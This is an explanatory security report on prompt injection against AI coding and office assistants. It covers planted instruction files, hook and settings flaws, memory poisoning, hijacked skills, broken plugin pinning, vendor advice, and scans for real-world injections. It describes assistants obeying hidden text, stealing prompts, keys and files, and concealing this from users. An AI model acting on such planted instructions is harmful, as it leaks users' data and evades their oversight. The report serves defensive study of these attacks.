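Anyone who copies a public code repository also gets its instruction files, and a programming assistant reads them as soon as it starts work there. In a demonstration by Mitiga, a cloud security company, a developer used Cursor to open a repository containing malicious instructions and asked how to run the project. The assistant read the instructions and began to carry them out. No approval prompts appeared because the developer had allowed Cursor to act without asking. The malicious text also included an instruction not to mention what the assistant was doing.

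Mitiga also scanned more than 50,000 files from over 7,000 public repositories for such instructions between April and June 2026 (*AI Agent Supply-Chain Malware in Instruction Files*, 2026). In June it reported one live case of a file with instructions for the assistant to capture a developer's prompts and send them to an outside server. Mitiga's *PromptLogger* later described six cases from public repositories.

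A PromptLogger is a text file that gets the assistant to record and send out the developer's prompts, the assistant's responses, access tokens and details of how the software runs in production. The assistant does this with its ordinary tools. The file doesn't need to target documents, because the assistant's responses about a confidential file often repeat its contents. According to Mitiga, these files contain no conventional malware and often leave the audit log empty.

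Researchers built the other cases so far as demonstrations, but people outside Mitiga put these files in public repositories. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) likewise describes an instruction file that someone planted on a customer's computer. Mitiga did not measure whether anyone lost data to the files it found, so they are better evidence that attackers are trying this method than that it is working. The 50,000 files also include hostile samples that Mitiga generated to train its scanner, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common PromptLoggers are.

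The scan also found configuration files that changed the address to which Claude Code sends its requests, so that every conversation passed through another party's server. The operator of that server could record or alter everything. This related risk involves no injected instructions, and the model has no chance to recognise an attack because the surrounding program applies the setting.

### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

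When a user opens a new folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. According to Anthropic, some project settings took effect before the user had answered. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several flaws in Claude Code, three of which involved code that ran before the user had consented.

In the most direct case, a developer copies a repository to review a colleague's proposed change, and the repository contains a settings file with a hook that an attacker wrote. Claude Code read project settings as it started up, so the hook ran before Claude Code asked whether to trust the project, and answering "no" could not prevent it.

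Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept the folder before it reads or runs anything in the project's configuration. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet, since a folder on the local disk feels safe but may have come from anywhere.

Check Point Research found that a repository's settings could control other features besides hooks. One flaw it reported exposed the user's Anthropic API key. BeyondMachines explains that in some business accounts such a key also gives access to project files shared by colleagues, so the damage could extend well beyond one developer's computer. It dates the patches to September 2025, October 2025 and January 2026.

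The fix restored the user's choice, but trusting a folder still permits a great deal. Datadog Security Labs found that once a user had trusted a folder, its files could start an attacker's program in both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex without using hooks, which Codex by then required users to review separately. Developers usually open a repository to find out what is in it, so they have to decide whether to trust it before they know its contents.

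### Text that returns in later sessions

The attacks on settings need a hostile folder, but injected text can make a harmless folder hostile by causing an assistant to save something there.

Suppose one of the twelve supplier invoices contains a request to edit the folder's instruction file rather than to send files. The request is for a note saying that copies of all summaries should go to a certain address "for the auditors". If the assistant complies, the user gets a correct summary and notices nothing. A month later the user deletes the invoice and asks for a summary of some contracts. The assistant reads the instruction file at the start of the session, finds the note and sends a copy of the summary to that address.

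By then, the text that entered as untrusted data ($D_U$ in Choi and colleagues' notation) has become part of the instructions ($I$). The second session contains no suspicious document for a filter to examine, and the note looks like the user's own preference. The note remains even if the user deletes the invoice or uninstalls the add-on that delivered it.

Besides memory and instruction files, Anthropic says injected text could survive in connected folders and in the working files that scheduled assistants keep between runs. It expects that products will increasingly need classifiers that check this material when a session starts. A similar problem arises within a single session when one assistant reads a web page and passes a summary to another. The second assistant may trust the summary more than it would trust the page, because the summary came from another assistant.

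Anthropic presents persistent memory poisoning as a growing threat but describes no incident. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports related attacks on programming assistants. A team tested Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI in the vendors' own repositories and, among other findings, gained lasting control of an assistant through workflow files that the assistant could edit. Datadog Security Labs mentions three malicious software packages that installed hooks in Claude Code that ran every time the developer reopened the project. The packages saved code instead of text, so the attack didn't depend on the model following planted instructions in later sessions. Text saved in an instruction file or memory is less reliable because the model might ignore it, but it has another chance to work in every session until someone finds it.

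### Skills and plugins that change after review

A skill is meant to contain instructions, so an attacker who writes one doesn't have to disguise orders as data. Daniel Vaughan's *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues tested 2,826 hostile skill files and found exploitation rates of about 96 per cent on Gemini CLI and 72 to 74 per cent on Qwen Code, an assistant from Alibaba. Choi and colleagues measured far lower rates for ordinary injection against the strongest defences, but a fair comparison would deliver the same instructions to the same assistant by both routes.

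Spreading a hostile skill also seems to be easy. The security company AIR built one and says in *Plugin4Shell* that it gained control of more than 26,000 agents after the skill spread. *Plugin4Shell* also cites AIR's earlier report that 925 skills already in use were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. A user could have inspected one of those skills carefully, found it harmless and later received a hostile version.

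The usual protection is *pinning*. A marketplace reviews one version of a plugin and records its *hash*, a string of characters that identifies that version. The assistant should then install only that version, even if the plugin's owner later publishes another.

On 17 September 2026, AIR reported that pinning did not work reliably in four widely used programming assistants: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each one requested the pinned version but did not check that it had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the assistant would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. The flaw is in how the assistants fetch plugins, so it exists whatever a plugin's skills contain and however well the model resists injection.

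The remedy is a short check in which the assistant compares the fetched code's hash with the pinned one and stops if they differ. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, reported four days later that Anthropic and OpenAI had added this check in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. AIR says that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem because the missing check belongs in the assistant.

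AIR calls the attack "zero-click", but the victim must already have a plugin installed, and the attacker must control its repository. The hijacked skills suggest that gaining this control is not hard. AIR demonstrated hostile code running with the employee's own access, which would be enough to steal files, but it does not report any real theft. AIR also sells its own marketplace, whose customers it describes as unaffected.

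### Local and remote add-ons

Pinning is possible only for add-ons that run on the user's computer. A user who pins a local connector can be reasonably sure that it won't change, provided that the assistant performs the check that AIR found missing. Many users don't pin their add-ons. Red Hat found that plugin updates often involve neither a fixed version nor a hash, so anyone who reinstalls such a plugin gets whatever its owner published last.

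A remote connector runs on its owner's server, so users cannot pin it to a fixed version. Invariant Labs uses the term "rug pull" for a malicious change to a tool's description after the user has approved it. Combined with shadowing, a rug pull would let a connector that had behaved well for months start redirecting emails without anyone calling its tools. Invariant Labs suggests that the assistant store a hash of each description and refuse to continue if it changes. This would not detect a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same. Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its own directory and tells users to treat all others as untrusted and try them on fake data first. Such a trial cannot reveal that a connector will become malicious later.

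Remote connectors are safer in one respect because their code does not run on the user's computer. A hostile one cannot search the disk itself and receives only what the assistant sends it. A hostile local connector can open the files directly, without deceiving a model. But users can inspect the code of a local connector and not that of a remote one, so they have to choose between being able to check the software and keeping it off their computer.

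Many add-ons combine fixed instructions with material fetched from elsewhere. Mitiga found instruction files in public repositories that gave the assistant standing permission to fetch material from an outside address. A user can pin such a file so that its text never changes, but whoever controls the address can still change what the assistant reads there.

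## Vendors' safety advice compared with how their products behave

Vendors leave part of the defence against prompt injection to users, although few users can check what a remote connector or an instruction file will fetch next month. Vendors advise them on which files to share, which content to trust and when to step in, but the products' default settings and advertised tasks often conflict with this advice. Claude Cowork is the clearest case because Anthropic has published several versions of its advice since January 2026.

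### Keeping sensitive files away

Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, copied the tips from Anthropic's help centre on launch day, 12 January. The first tip was to "avoid granting access to local files with sensitive information, like financial documents". Anthropic repeated this advice word for word on 10 February and again in the autumn 2026 version, *Use Claude Cowork safely*. By that standard, the assistant should never have had access to the folder of twelve supplier invoices.

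Anthropic's marketing recommends the opposite. Its guide *Reconcile transactions across your accounts* tells customers to give Cowork "access to the folder with your financial files" and to work on something else while it matches the transactions in their bank statements. The company's catalogue of suggested uses, *Cowork*, still listed that guide in May 2026, and also suggested drafting a credit memo from a borrower's filings and sorting contracts and records for a compliance audit. In November, the *Claude Cowork* product page suggested pointing the assistant at a folder of budget files.

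The safety page suggests a dedicated working folder. This is good advice for keeping the assistant away from files a task doesn't need, but it doesn't help when the task requires sensitive files. For example, a bookkeeper who follows the advice literally cannot use Cowork to reconcile accounts.

The advice is also hard to follow when the task is tidying up, because people who want this done no longer know what is on their desktop and can't easily remove the sensitive files first. Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop* invites people to give Cowork access to a cluttered desktop "and walk away". In its example, Claude sorts more than 180 items by reading what is in them. The guide suggests that nervous users start with just their Downloads or Documents folder, but files from strangers usually end up in Downloads. PromptArmor cited the conflict between this use and the advice on sensitive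 files as a reason for publishing its Cowork attack.

The same guide says that "nothing gets uploaded anywhere". Anthropic wrote the guide when Cowork ran on the user's computer, but even then the model ran on Anthropic's servers, which had to receive the text of any file the model read. The autumn safety page says more clearly that Anthropic's servers process any local files Claude opens.

### Watching for suspicious actions

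Another of the launch-day tips was to "monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected the same day that it was unfair to ask this of "regular non-programmer users", and PromptArmor quoted his objection with approval two days later. Anthropic had built Cowork for those users. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, an earlier page from the preview period, explains that the people who most needed such a tool were not developers. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Apostol that non-technical users don't usually know how to isolate an assistant or avoid risky connectors, so people who understand AI well are protected while the rest are disproportionately exposed.

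Expertise might not have helped much in the Cowork theft. The app showed the upload as a collapsed block labelled "Running command", which the user had to expand to see the request. Because the request went to Anthropic's own address, the user could have recognised the theft only by noticing that the secret key in the request belonged to somebody else.

Anthropic concedes that people cannot check every command. Since at least February, it has told them to look for patterns instead, such as Claude opening files or websites they didn't mention, or doing more than they asked. Opening the stolen loan estimate would not have looked suspicious by this standard either, since the file was in the folder the user had asked Cowork to analyse.

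Ordinary tasks also produce a lot of activity to watch. In his first trial, Willison asked Cowork which of his unfinished blog posts were closest to ready. It found 46 recent drafts and ran 44 web searches to see which he had already published. He could easily have missed one hostile request among those searches.

Even an attentive user may notice an attack too late to prevent theft. According to the autumn safety page, if Claude reads malicious content in the middle of a task, "it could act on those instructions before you notice". Stopping the task can prevent further theft but can't retrieve files that have already been sent.

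The product page promises that Claude "shows each step", including the files it opens and the tools it uses. That fits poorly with its other promise, that scheduled tasks will run unattended with the laptop closed. The safety page acknowledges that nobody can monitor those tasks as they happen. It tells users to keep sensitive files and outgoing messages out of them, and to review the results after each run. Such a review might reveal a corrupted summary, but it could miss a theft, because the summary can still be correct after data is stolen.

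During the preview, Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* warned that staff might not understand how much access they were granting, and that Cowork could process student records with no audit trail. Anthropic has since partly fixed the lack of an audit trail. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can send records of Cowork's activity to their own security monitoring systems, and Anthropic's compliance tools now cover sessions on the web and on phones. A security team can use these records to investigate a leak, but someone still has to recognise the leak in them.

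### Anthropic's case for warning people and releasing early

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), described the risk of prompt injection and called the safety of agents "still an active area of development in the industry". The company said it was releasing Cowork early to learn what people would use it for and how to make it safer. It first offered Cowork to subscribers on its most expensive individual plans. On its safety page, the company still describes the chance of an attack as "non-zero".

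Willison accepted much of this. He thought the warnings were honest, because a vendor can filter attacks but cannot guarantee that no future attack will get through. He also admitted that he habitually ran Claude Code with its permission checks off, and said that people would be slow to take prompt injection seriously until a high-profile incident occurred. If even the man who named the problem takes this risk for convenience, clearer warnings alone are unlikely to change how most people behave.

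The argument for a staged release would be stronger if Anthropic had slowed down when a problem appeared, but the release dates don't suggest that it delayed any stage because of PromptArmor's report. PromptArmor published its attack on 14 January. Anthropic opened Cowork to subscribers paying $20 a month on 16 January, the same day Apostol reported that changes to the virtual machine were planned. It added business customers on 23 January and Windows users on 10 February.

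Anthropic has also dropped the preview label. In February it described Cowork on its safety page as "a research preview with unique risks", so readers could at least tell that they were choosing something experimental. By autumn, it was merging Cowork into its ordinary chat product, where Claude decides whether a request needs a quick answer or a longer task. Users still choose which folders to connect, but many of them will no longer make a separate decision to use an agent.

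Anthropic has consistently told users that they remain responsible for what Claude does on their behalf. In February, its examples covered messages, purchases, data and the rules of other websites. The autumn version adds scheduled tasks, which Anthropic says users cannot supervise in real time, and "computer use", in which Claude operates the screen directly.

The Decoder, a technology news site, argued at launch that IT administrators, not individuals who have never heard of prompt injection, should decide what an assistant can access. That would suit a company with an IT department, but a freelancer with a folder of client contracts has nobody to ask and will mostly keep the default settings.

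Some of the advice is reasonable even for that freelancer. Komando (2026), in *AI apps want the keys to your computer*, tells consumers to connect one folder instead of the whole disk, to disconnect services they aren't using, and to make the assistant ask before it sends an email. Anthropic offers similar settings. A user can follow this advice once, before the task starts, without having to recognise an attack. Willison's objection applies to the advice to watch for suspicious actions, which requires constant attention and some knowledge of what an attack looks like.

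### Default settings

The safety page advises users to switch to Manual mode when a task involves sensitive files, when trying a new tool, or when a mistake would be hard to undo. Yet on 22 October 2026, an update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that Auto would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and Team customers the following week. Someone who connects a folder of bank statements without changing the mode therefore starts in one that Anthropic advises against for sensitive files. Enterprise accounts still start in Manual.

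Anthropic defends the new default by arguing that people approve nearly every prompt, so an automated check protects them better. This seems to conflict with the advice to use Manual for the most sensitive work. Both could be right if people who choose Manual for one important task read the prompts more carefully than people who see them all day. That is plausible, but it assumes that users will know when to switch to Manual.

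Embrace The Red reported in October 2025 that Anthropic's documentation said the default list of approved network domains "balances functionality with security". A separate section warned that an attacker could trick Claude into sending data to third parties, and recommended watching Claude and stopping it if necessary. Rehberger thought users would assume the default was safe, and his upload attack worked with that default in place.

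The proxy that Anthropic later added closed that route in Cowork, but users can still misunderstand what the egress settings cover. Anthropic's getting-started guide says that Cowork's network access follows the user's egress settings, but the safety page says that those settings don't apply to web search, web fetching, connectors or the Chrome extension. A user who read only the guide could block every outside domain and believe that no data could leave, even though Cowork could still send email through a connected mailbox.

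Anthropic's newer "Always ask" setting, which it was introducing gradually in autumn 2026, lets users require approval for a chosen connector tool in every mode, including Auto. It suits a tool that sends email, because Claude must ask the user just before data might leave. But the setting applies only to that tool, and Anthropic warns that Claude may be able to get the same information through another tool without asking. Choosing "Always allow" later, even on a phone, overrides it.

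Microsoft is more cautious about switching its assistants on. Komando reported in October that Windows' experimental agent features were off by default, although once enabled, an agent could work in the Documents, Desktop, Downloads and Pictures folders. Copilot Cowork likewise needs an administrator to turn it on. In May 2026, however, it could send messages to the user's own account without approval, although Microsoft's documentation suggested tighter controls. Those messages could load outside images. Otherwise, the exception might have been as harmless as it probably seemed.

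OpenAI's Dots and ChatGPT Work also start with limited access to local files. These defaults protect users who never grant more access, but they do less for users who grant more because a task requires it. Most of the demonstrated thefts took place in the second situation.

Google's defaults in Antigravity were less cautious. They left human review to the model's judgement and approved webhook.site. Users could have changed both settings, but they would first have had to know the recommended ones were risky.

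In August 2025, Cursor advised developers to use only connectors that read trusted content, but left them to find out where that content came from. Comet users no longer have to follow any advice about local files, because Perplexity changed the browser in February 2026 so that its assistant cannot open them.

Apple is making a similar change in its operating system. Komando reported that Apple was tightening Full Disk Access, a Mac permission that AI apps had begun using to reach files, emails, texts and browsing history.

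### How vendors classified the reports

If a vendor counts a weakness as a security flaw in its product, its engineers have a defect to repair, but if it regards the weakness as a known limitation of language models, users are often left to protect themselves by following the vendor's safety advice.

When Anthropic closed Rehberger's report on 25 October 2025, it called the upload attack a model safety issue. Rehberger disagreed, writing that "safety protects you from accidents" while security protects against adversaries. According to Techzine's *Vulnerability in Claude enables data leak via prompt*, Anthropic said that it knew of the risk and that users should watch for anything suspicious and interrupt Claude if they noticed it. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic reversed its decision to close the report on 30 October, after Rehberger had published. Anthropic blamed a "process hiccup"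 and confirmed that researchers could report such leaks as vulnerabilities.

Rehberger's report was first classified as a problem with the wrong part of the product. The eventual fix was to check whose account an upload was going to, and it did not change the model. Even after the report was accepted, the repair was slow. The route was still open 81 days after Rehberger reported it, when PromptArmor used it against Cowork.

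Other companies have had much the same flaw, in which an attacker can use an address on the approved list. Willison's running collection of data leaks includes two more examples, from the business software company Salesforce and from Superhuman, which makes an email assistant. The four vendors handled the flaw very differently.

| Product and date of publication | Approved address that the attacker could use | How the vendor handled it |
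|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | An expired domain, which the researchers registered themselves | Corrected the list and added a check on outgoing links |
| Claude, October 2025 | Anthropic's own API | Closed the report as out of scope, accepted it five days later, and fixed the route after the Cowork theft |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | webhook.site, which records incoming requests | Already listed this kind of leak as a known issue |
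| Superhuman AI, January 2026 | Google Docs, where an online form can store data sent to it | Treated it as a high-priority incident and fixed it |

Superhuman and Salesforce fixed the list of addresses their products could contact, which was within their control, rather than blaming the model for obeying a stranger's text. Willison, who praised Superhuman's response, thinks the route by which data leaves is generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove.

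Google's public list of known issues for Antigravity included data theft and the running of hostile code through its browser assistant. Google said it was working to fix the listed issues, and researchers could not claim a reward for reporting them. A reasonable argument for this policy is that it saves a company from paying repeatedly for the same discovery and admits the problem openly. But the list covered a whole class of attacks, including ones that depended on a specific and easily corrected mistake, such as approving webhook.site. The policy also gave researchers little reason to report privately, and PromptArmor went straight to publication. The list was on a site for bug hunters, where few developers using Antigravity would have seen it.

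In another Antigravity report, a researcher found that the editor would send out data in the address of an image. The researcher said that Google had classed this as "intended behavior", which makes a fix seem less likely than if Google had called it a known issue.

Cursor's reply about the Jira attack also used the words "known issue", followed by its advice on choosing connectors. Willison pointed out that to follow this advice, users would have to remove their exposure to untrusted content, which is difficult because an attacker has so many ways to get text in front of a model. Cursor had a stronger excuse than Google because it had not made the connector, the ticket system or the link to the support desk, but it did make the program that let text from a ticket lead to a web request containing a secret.

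Anthropic has rejected other reports on the ground that the attack depends on something the attacker or user has already done outside its control. It declined to fix LayerX's attack through Claude Desktop extensions, which users choose to install. In July 2026, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026), it did not consider a report about Cowork's sandbox a security issue because the attacker would first need to be running code on the user's computer. The second argument is stronger, since someone who can already run code there may be able to read the files without Claude, while LayerX's attacker started with only a calendar invitation.

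Ayush Paul's report that month, on the leak through Claude's tool for reading web pages, had a different outcome. Anthropic fixed the flaw but paid no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. If so, it had left the flaw in place until an outsider demonstrated the leak.

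## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Nearly all the thefts described so far were researchers' demonstrations. In 2026 several teams looked for real attacks by scanning the web for injected text, investigating alerts on customers' computers and reading criminal forums. They found thousands of injections, but very few were written to obtain private data. The web scans did not identify anyone whose files had been stolen.

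### Scans of the public web

Web pages are the easiest place to look for injections because public archives contain billions of pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest scan with a published count, and Google described a similar scan in April 2026. In March, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, reported on pages that the company's own monitoring had flagged. Forcepoint did the same in April (Sewani, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*).

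| Study | What it searched | Injections found | Injections seeking data | Victims named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive, plus two search engines for internet servers | 15,387 | 13 | None |
| Google | Monthly archives of 2 to 3 billion pages each | No total | "A small number" | None |
| Unit 42 | Pages in Palo Alto Networks' monitoring data | No total, but 12 detailed cases | 1 of the 12 | None |
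| Sewani | Live pages containing any of four stock phrases | 10 | 1 of the 10 | None |

These counts overlap. Unit 42 and Sewani both list the same site, which has a hidden instruction to pay someone $5,000 through PayPal.

Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They reviewed the 31,206 matches in context and rejected just over half, often because the page only discussed such attacks. In the web archive itself, they found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

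Website operators wrote about four fifths of the injections in the archive, often to interfere with AI systems that read their sites. The most common one asks for random numbers instead of a useful answer. Others forbid reuse of the site's text or test whether a visitor is a bot. Less than 2 per cent of the injections were in comments and forum posts, where an outsider could plant an attack on someone else's site. Of the 13 injections that requested data, nine asked for the AI system's own instructions and four for other secrets.

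The security companies describe their findings in more alarming terms than Google does. Unit 42 calls the technique "actively weaponized", while Google mostly saw website authors running experiments or pranks on similar pages. Part of the difference is that Unit 42 rates an injection by the harm it would do if an AI system obeyed it, however unlikely that is. It rates attempts to destroy data as critical, and these made up 14.2 per cent of the injections in its monitoring data. Google found similar commands but thought they were unlikely to work.

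The security companies' two examples of data theft are also weak. Unit 42 cites a request in the copyright notice of a personal website for any AI system working at a company to provide that company's contact details. Sewani cites a request for a secret API key, placed in a part of a web page's code that visitors don't see. The same passage contains an order not to reveal "the flag". In hacking contests, a flag is the secret text that players have to find, so the author may only have wanted to stop players from using AI.

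Some of the pages clearly belong to criminals. In December 2025 Unit 42 found a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injections meant to get an AI ad-review system to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a real ad-checking system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported in July 2026 on two more campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler. One was a payment scam posing as software documentation, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers had pushed their pages up the search rankings so that AI agents would find them. An assistant may therefore meet a hostile page far more often than one time in 124,000.

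Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6 per cent. Closed-source models, the kind that most commercial assistants use, did so in five of 800 runs, or 0.6 per cent. The highest rate was 8 per cent, for small open models that received pages as plain text without the formatting that reveals hidden passages. Some of the other runs failed only because the page was too long for the model, which is not evidence of resistance. The test also gave the models no tools, so it measured whether they would follow crude instructions when writing a summary and did not show whether an assistant would send out a file.

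All four studies probably miss the more dangerous injections. Three of them describe searching for stock phrases, but several of the demonstrated attacks would have matched few or none of those phrases. The hostile skill used against Copilot Cowork, for example, claimed there was a service for adding document previews. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99 per cent of the injections they found try to replace the AI system's task, but that figure partly reflects the phrases they searched for. A website can also serve hostile text only to AI agents and show an archive's crawler a harmless page. Above all, public archives don't contain anyone's mailbox, calendar or shared documents, where many of the demonstrated file thefts began.

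It is also hard to tell how fast the problem is growing. Google found 32 per cent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 but published no totals, so the rise could have been, for example, from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

### Tools for sale on criminal forums

Criminals have begun to build tools for attacks through the private channels that web scans don't cover. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in late July 2026, describes products sold on closed forums to generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing injected text. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month.

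Proofpoint's examples are much closer to the researchers' demonstrations than to the injections on the public web. One is a PDF of an ordinary non-disclosure agreement that also contains an instruction to send all Excel files to an email address. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, found nothing wrong with it. Another example is a tool that disguises its instructions as the agenda in a meeting invitation. The invitation appears in the victim's calendar even if the victim never accepts it, and an assistant that summarises the calendar may then upload financial data to the attacker. A third example is an advertisement with an image whose description contains instructions to steal passwords from local files.

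Proofpoint doesn't know how well these tools work, and an advertisement doesn't prove that anyone has bought one or stolen anything with it. Proofpoint doubts that an assistant would process the text in the PDF, because of where the text sits in the file. Its researchers had not seen the techniques in regular or large-scale use, and in November *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) still described them as not known to be widespread. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still works so well. That is plausible, but criminals' incentives could change quickly as more people give assistants access to their files and mail.

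### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security discovered the planted instruction file that David described after a fairly routine alert. According to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, its software stopped a customer's coding assistant from installing a package already known to be malicious. The company traced the assistant's decision to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, written to look like engineering notes. The attack failed because no code ran before the installation was blocked.

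Nobody knew how the file had got there. Forever Security suspected a website, because a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without the visitor's approval and can choose the file's name and contents. Its researchers tested the idea by building a page that did this. They also ran the attacker's own file with OpenAI's Codex in an isolated virtual machine, and Codex fetched and ran the malicious package. They report reproducing the attack on Claude Code too. The planted file gets the assistant to change its own settings, which lets the attacker run code or take the user's login token.

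The test proves only that a website could have delivered the file. Another program might have put it on the customer's machine, or the customer might have downloaded it with something else and forgotten. Forever Security's executive summary obscures this uncertainty by describing delivery by a website and then adding that "we caught it on a real customer's machine".

The company also says that about half of its customers run a coding assistant inside the Downloads folder. In the same article, it says that half of the companies it measured had employees running these assistants at all. Both can be true only if nearly every company that uses such an assistant has someone running it in Downloads, a share that seems high.

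Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an assistant that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Vendors could still change the design so that the assistant asks for approval before following an instruction file it finds in Downloads, as operating systems already do before running a program from the internet. This would also matter to office workers, because Anthropic's guide suggests Downloads as a cautious first folder to share with Cowork.

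Google's security staff found a similar file, a skill that someone had submitted to VirusTotal, and described it in *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026). The skill contained instructions to send API keys, access tokens and configuration files to outside addresses as "maintenance", and not to mention this to the user. No antivirus program had flagged it in nearly two months. However, people submit files to VirusTotal for many reasons, including to test their own work, so its presence there doesn't prove it ever reached a victim's assistant.

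CodingEagles, a small company, reports in its *Post-mortem* (2026) that a malicious package used prompt injection to take over its coding assistant and spread hostile code through at least eight projects. The company links the package to a North Korean campaign. This is the victim's own account, and the package also contained conventional malware, so the case is weaker evidence about prompt injection than a theft carried out by text alone would be.

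### Why past thefts are hard to find

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so its owner has no obvious reason to suspect theft. Since the assistant's logs show only an authorised request, an investigator would have to link that request to something the assistant had read shortly before. Underhill recommends that companies log both the outside content an assistant reads and the tools it then uses, and treat an unexpected connection after the assistant reads such content as a warning sign.

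Even with good logs, the hostile text may be gone by the time anyone looks for it. Khodayari and colleagues reopened the pages they had studied in January 2026, about three months after the archive had copied most of them. Roughly a third of the injections in HTML elements had disappeared. Attackers can also remove the text on purpose. The calendar invitation that Proofpoint saw included an instruction to delete it once the data had been sent.

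The Downloads case shows how much detection can depend on luck. The alert went off because the attacker used a package already known to be malicious. If the file had contained only instructions to send out the user's login token, it would not have triggered that alert, and the customer might never have found it.

Security companies also see mainly attacks on their own customers, which tend to be businesses that pay for monitoring. The attacks they have caught on computers mostly involve coding assistants, perhaps because developers adopted assistants early and employers monitor developers' computers closely. A freelancer who gives Cowork access to a folder of client contracts probably has nobody monitoring for leaks.

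The number of injections on the web is therefore a poor guide to the number of victims. An estimate would also need to include how many assistants read each injection, how many obeyed it, and how many of those had both private files and a way to send them out. Even a low success rate can produce many victims. If a criminal sent a poisoned invoice to 10,000 firms whose assistants could leak files, and 0.6 per cent obeyed, 60 firms would lose data. The 0.6 per cent comes from summaries of web pages, so the rate for a well-written invoice could be much higher or lower.

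The scarcity of confirmed victims is still some evidence against large-scale theft. Criminals usually use the passwords they steal and often threaten to publish stolen company files, so widespread theft would probably have been discovered even if the logs looked normal. But a competitor who copied one firm's price list would do neither, so that theft could go unnoticed.

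## Why language models do not reliably separate instructions from data

Nearly all the attacks so far, whether by criminals or researchers, depend on a model acting on text that it was only supposed to read. Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases for which developers found a reliable fix. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, against expecting a similar fix for prompt injection.

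### How databases solved the problem

SQL is a language programs use to give commands to a database. Suppose a website lets customers look up invoices by supplier name. A careless program builds the SQL command by putting quotation marks around whatever the customer types. If the customer types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the database treats that mark as the end of the name and runs the rest as a command.

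A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the name separately:

```
Command:  SELECT total FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?
Value:    whatever the customer typed
```

The database parses the command before it receives the value for the question mark, so the value cannot change what the command does. The database only compares the value with the supplier names in its table. If a customer types SQL, the database searches for a supplier with that text as its name and finds none. The protection works however the attacker words the text, because the system doesn't have to recognise an attack.

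A language model has no separate step for distinguishing instructions from data. It processes the whole context as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Labels that mark a document, such as an invoice, as data are tokens too, so they influence the prediction in the same way as the document does. Training can make a model more likely to follow these labels, but it can't guarantee that it will.

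David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a term for a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its powers. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the harm a confused model can do.

Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites relied on databases and few had protected them. It took another decade of breaches for the attack to become rare. David C fears that companies will repeat this pattern as they build AI into most of their applications. Unlike web developers in 2010, they would not have a complete fix to adopt.

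### Role confusion

Vendors try to show models where text comes from by tagging each part of the context with a role, such as user message or tool output. They also train models to give some roles more authority than others. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how models handle these roles internally.

They took ordinary passages from the web and wrapped each one in five different tags: system prompt, user message, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and tool output. At every token, a model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to work out from the hidden state which tag surrounded the text. Because the wording was the same under all five tags, the probe could learn only the traces left by the tags themselves. For a token $t$ with hidden state $h_t$, it produces scores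 such as

$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t),$$

the probability that the token belongs to a user's message.

The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. The model's reasoning scored an average of 85 per cent on the reasoning scale with the correct tags and 83 per cent with no tags. Writing style affected the scores more than the tags did, since the reasoning still scored 85 per cent as reasoning and only 2 per cent as user text when the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags.

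Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in 200 real conversations across four models. When they wrapped users' messages in tool tags, as a command hidden in a web page would be, the messages still had an average Userness of 76 to 88 per cent. They call this *role confusion*, in which text that sounds like a user gains some of a user's authority, whatever its tag.

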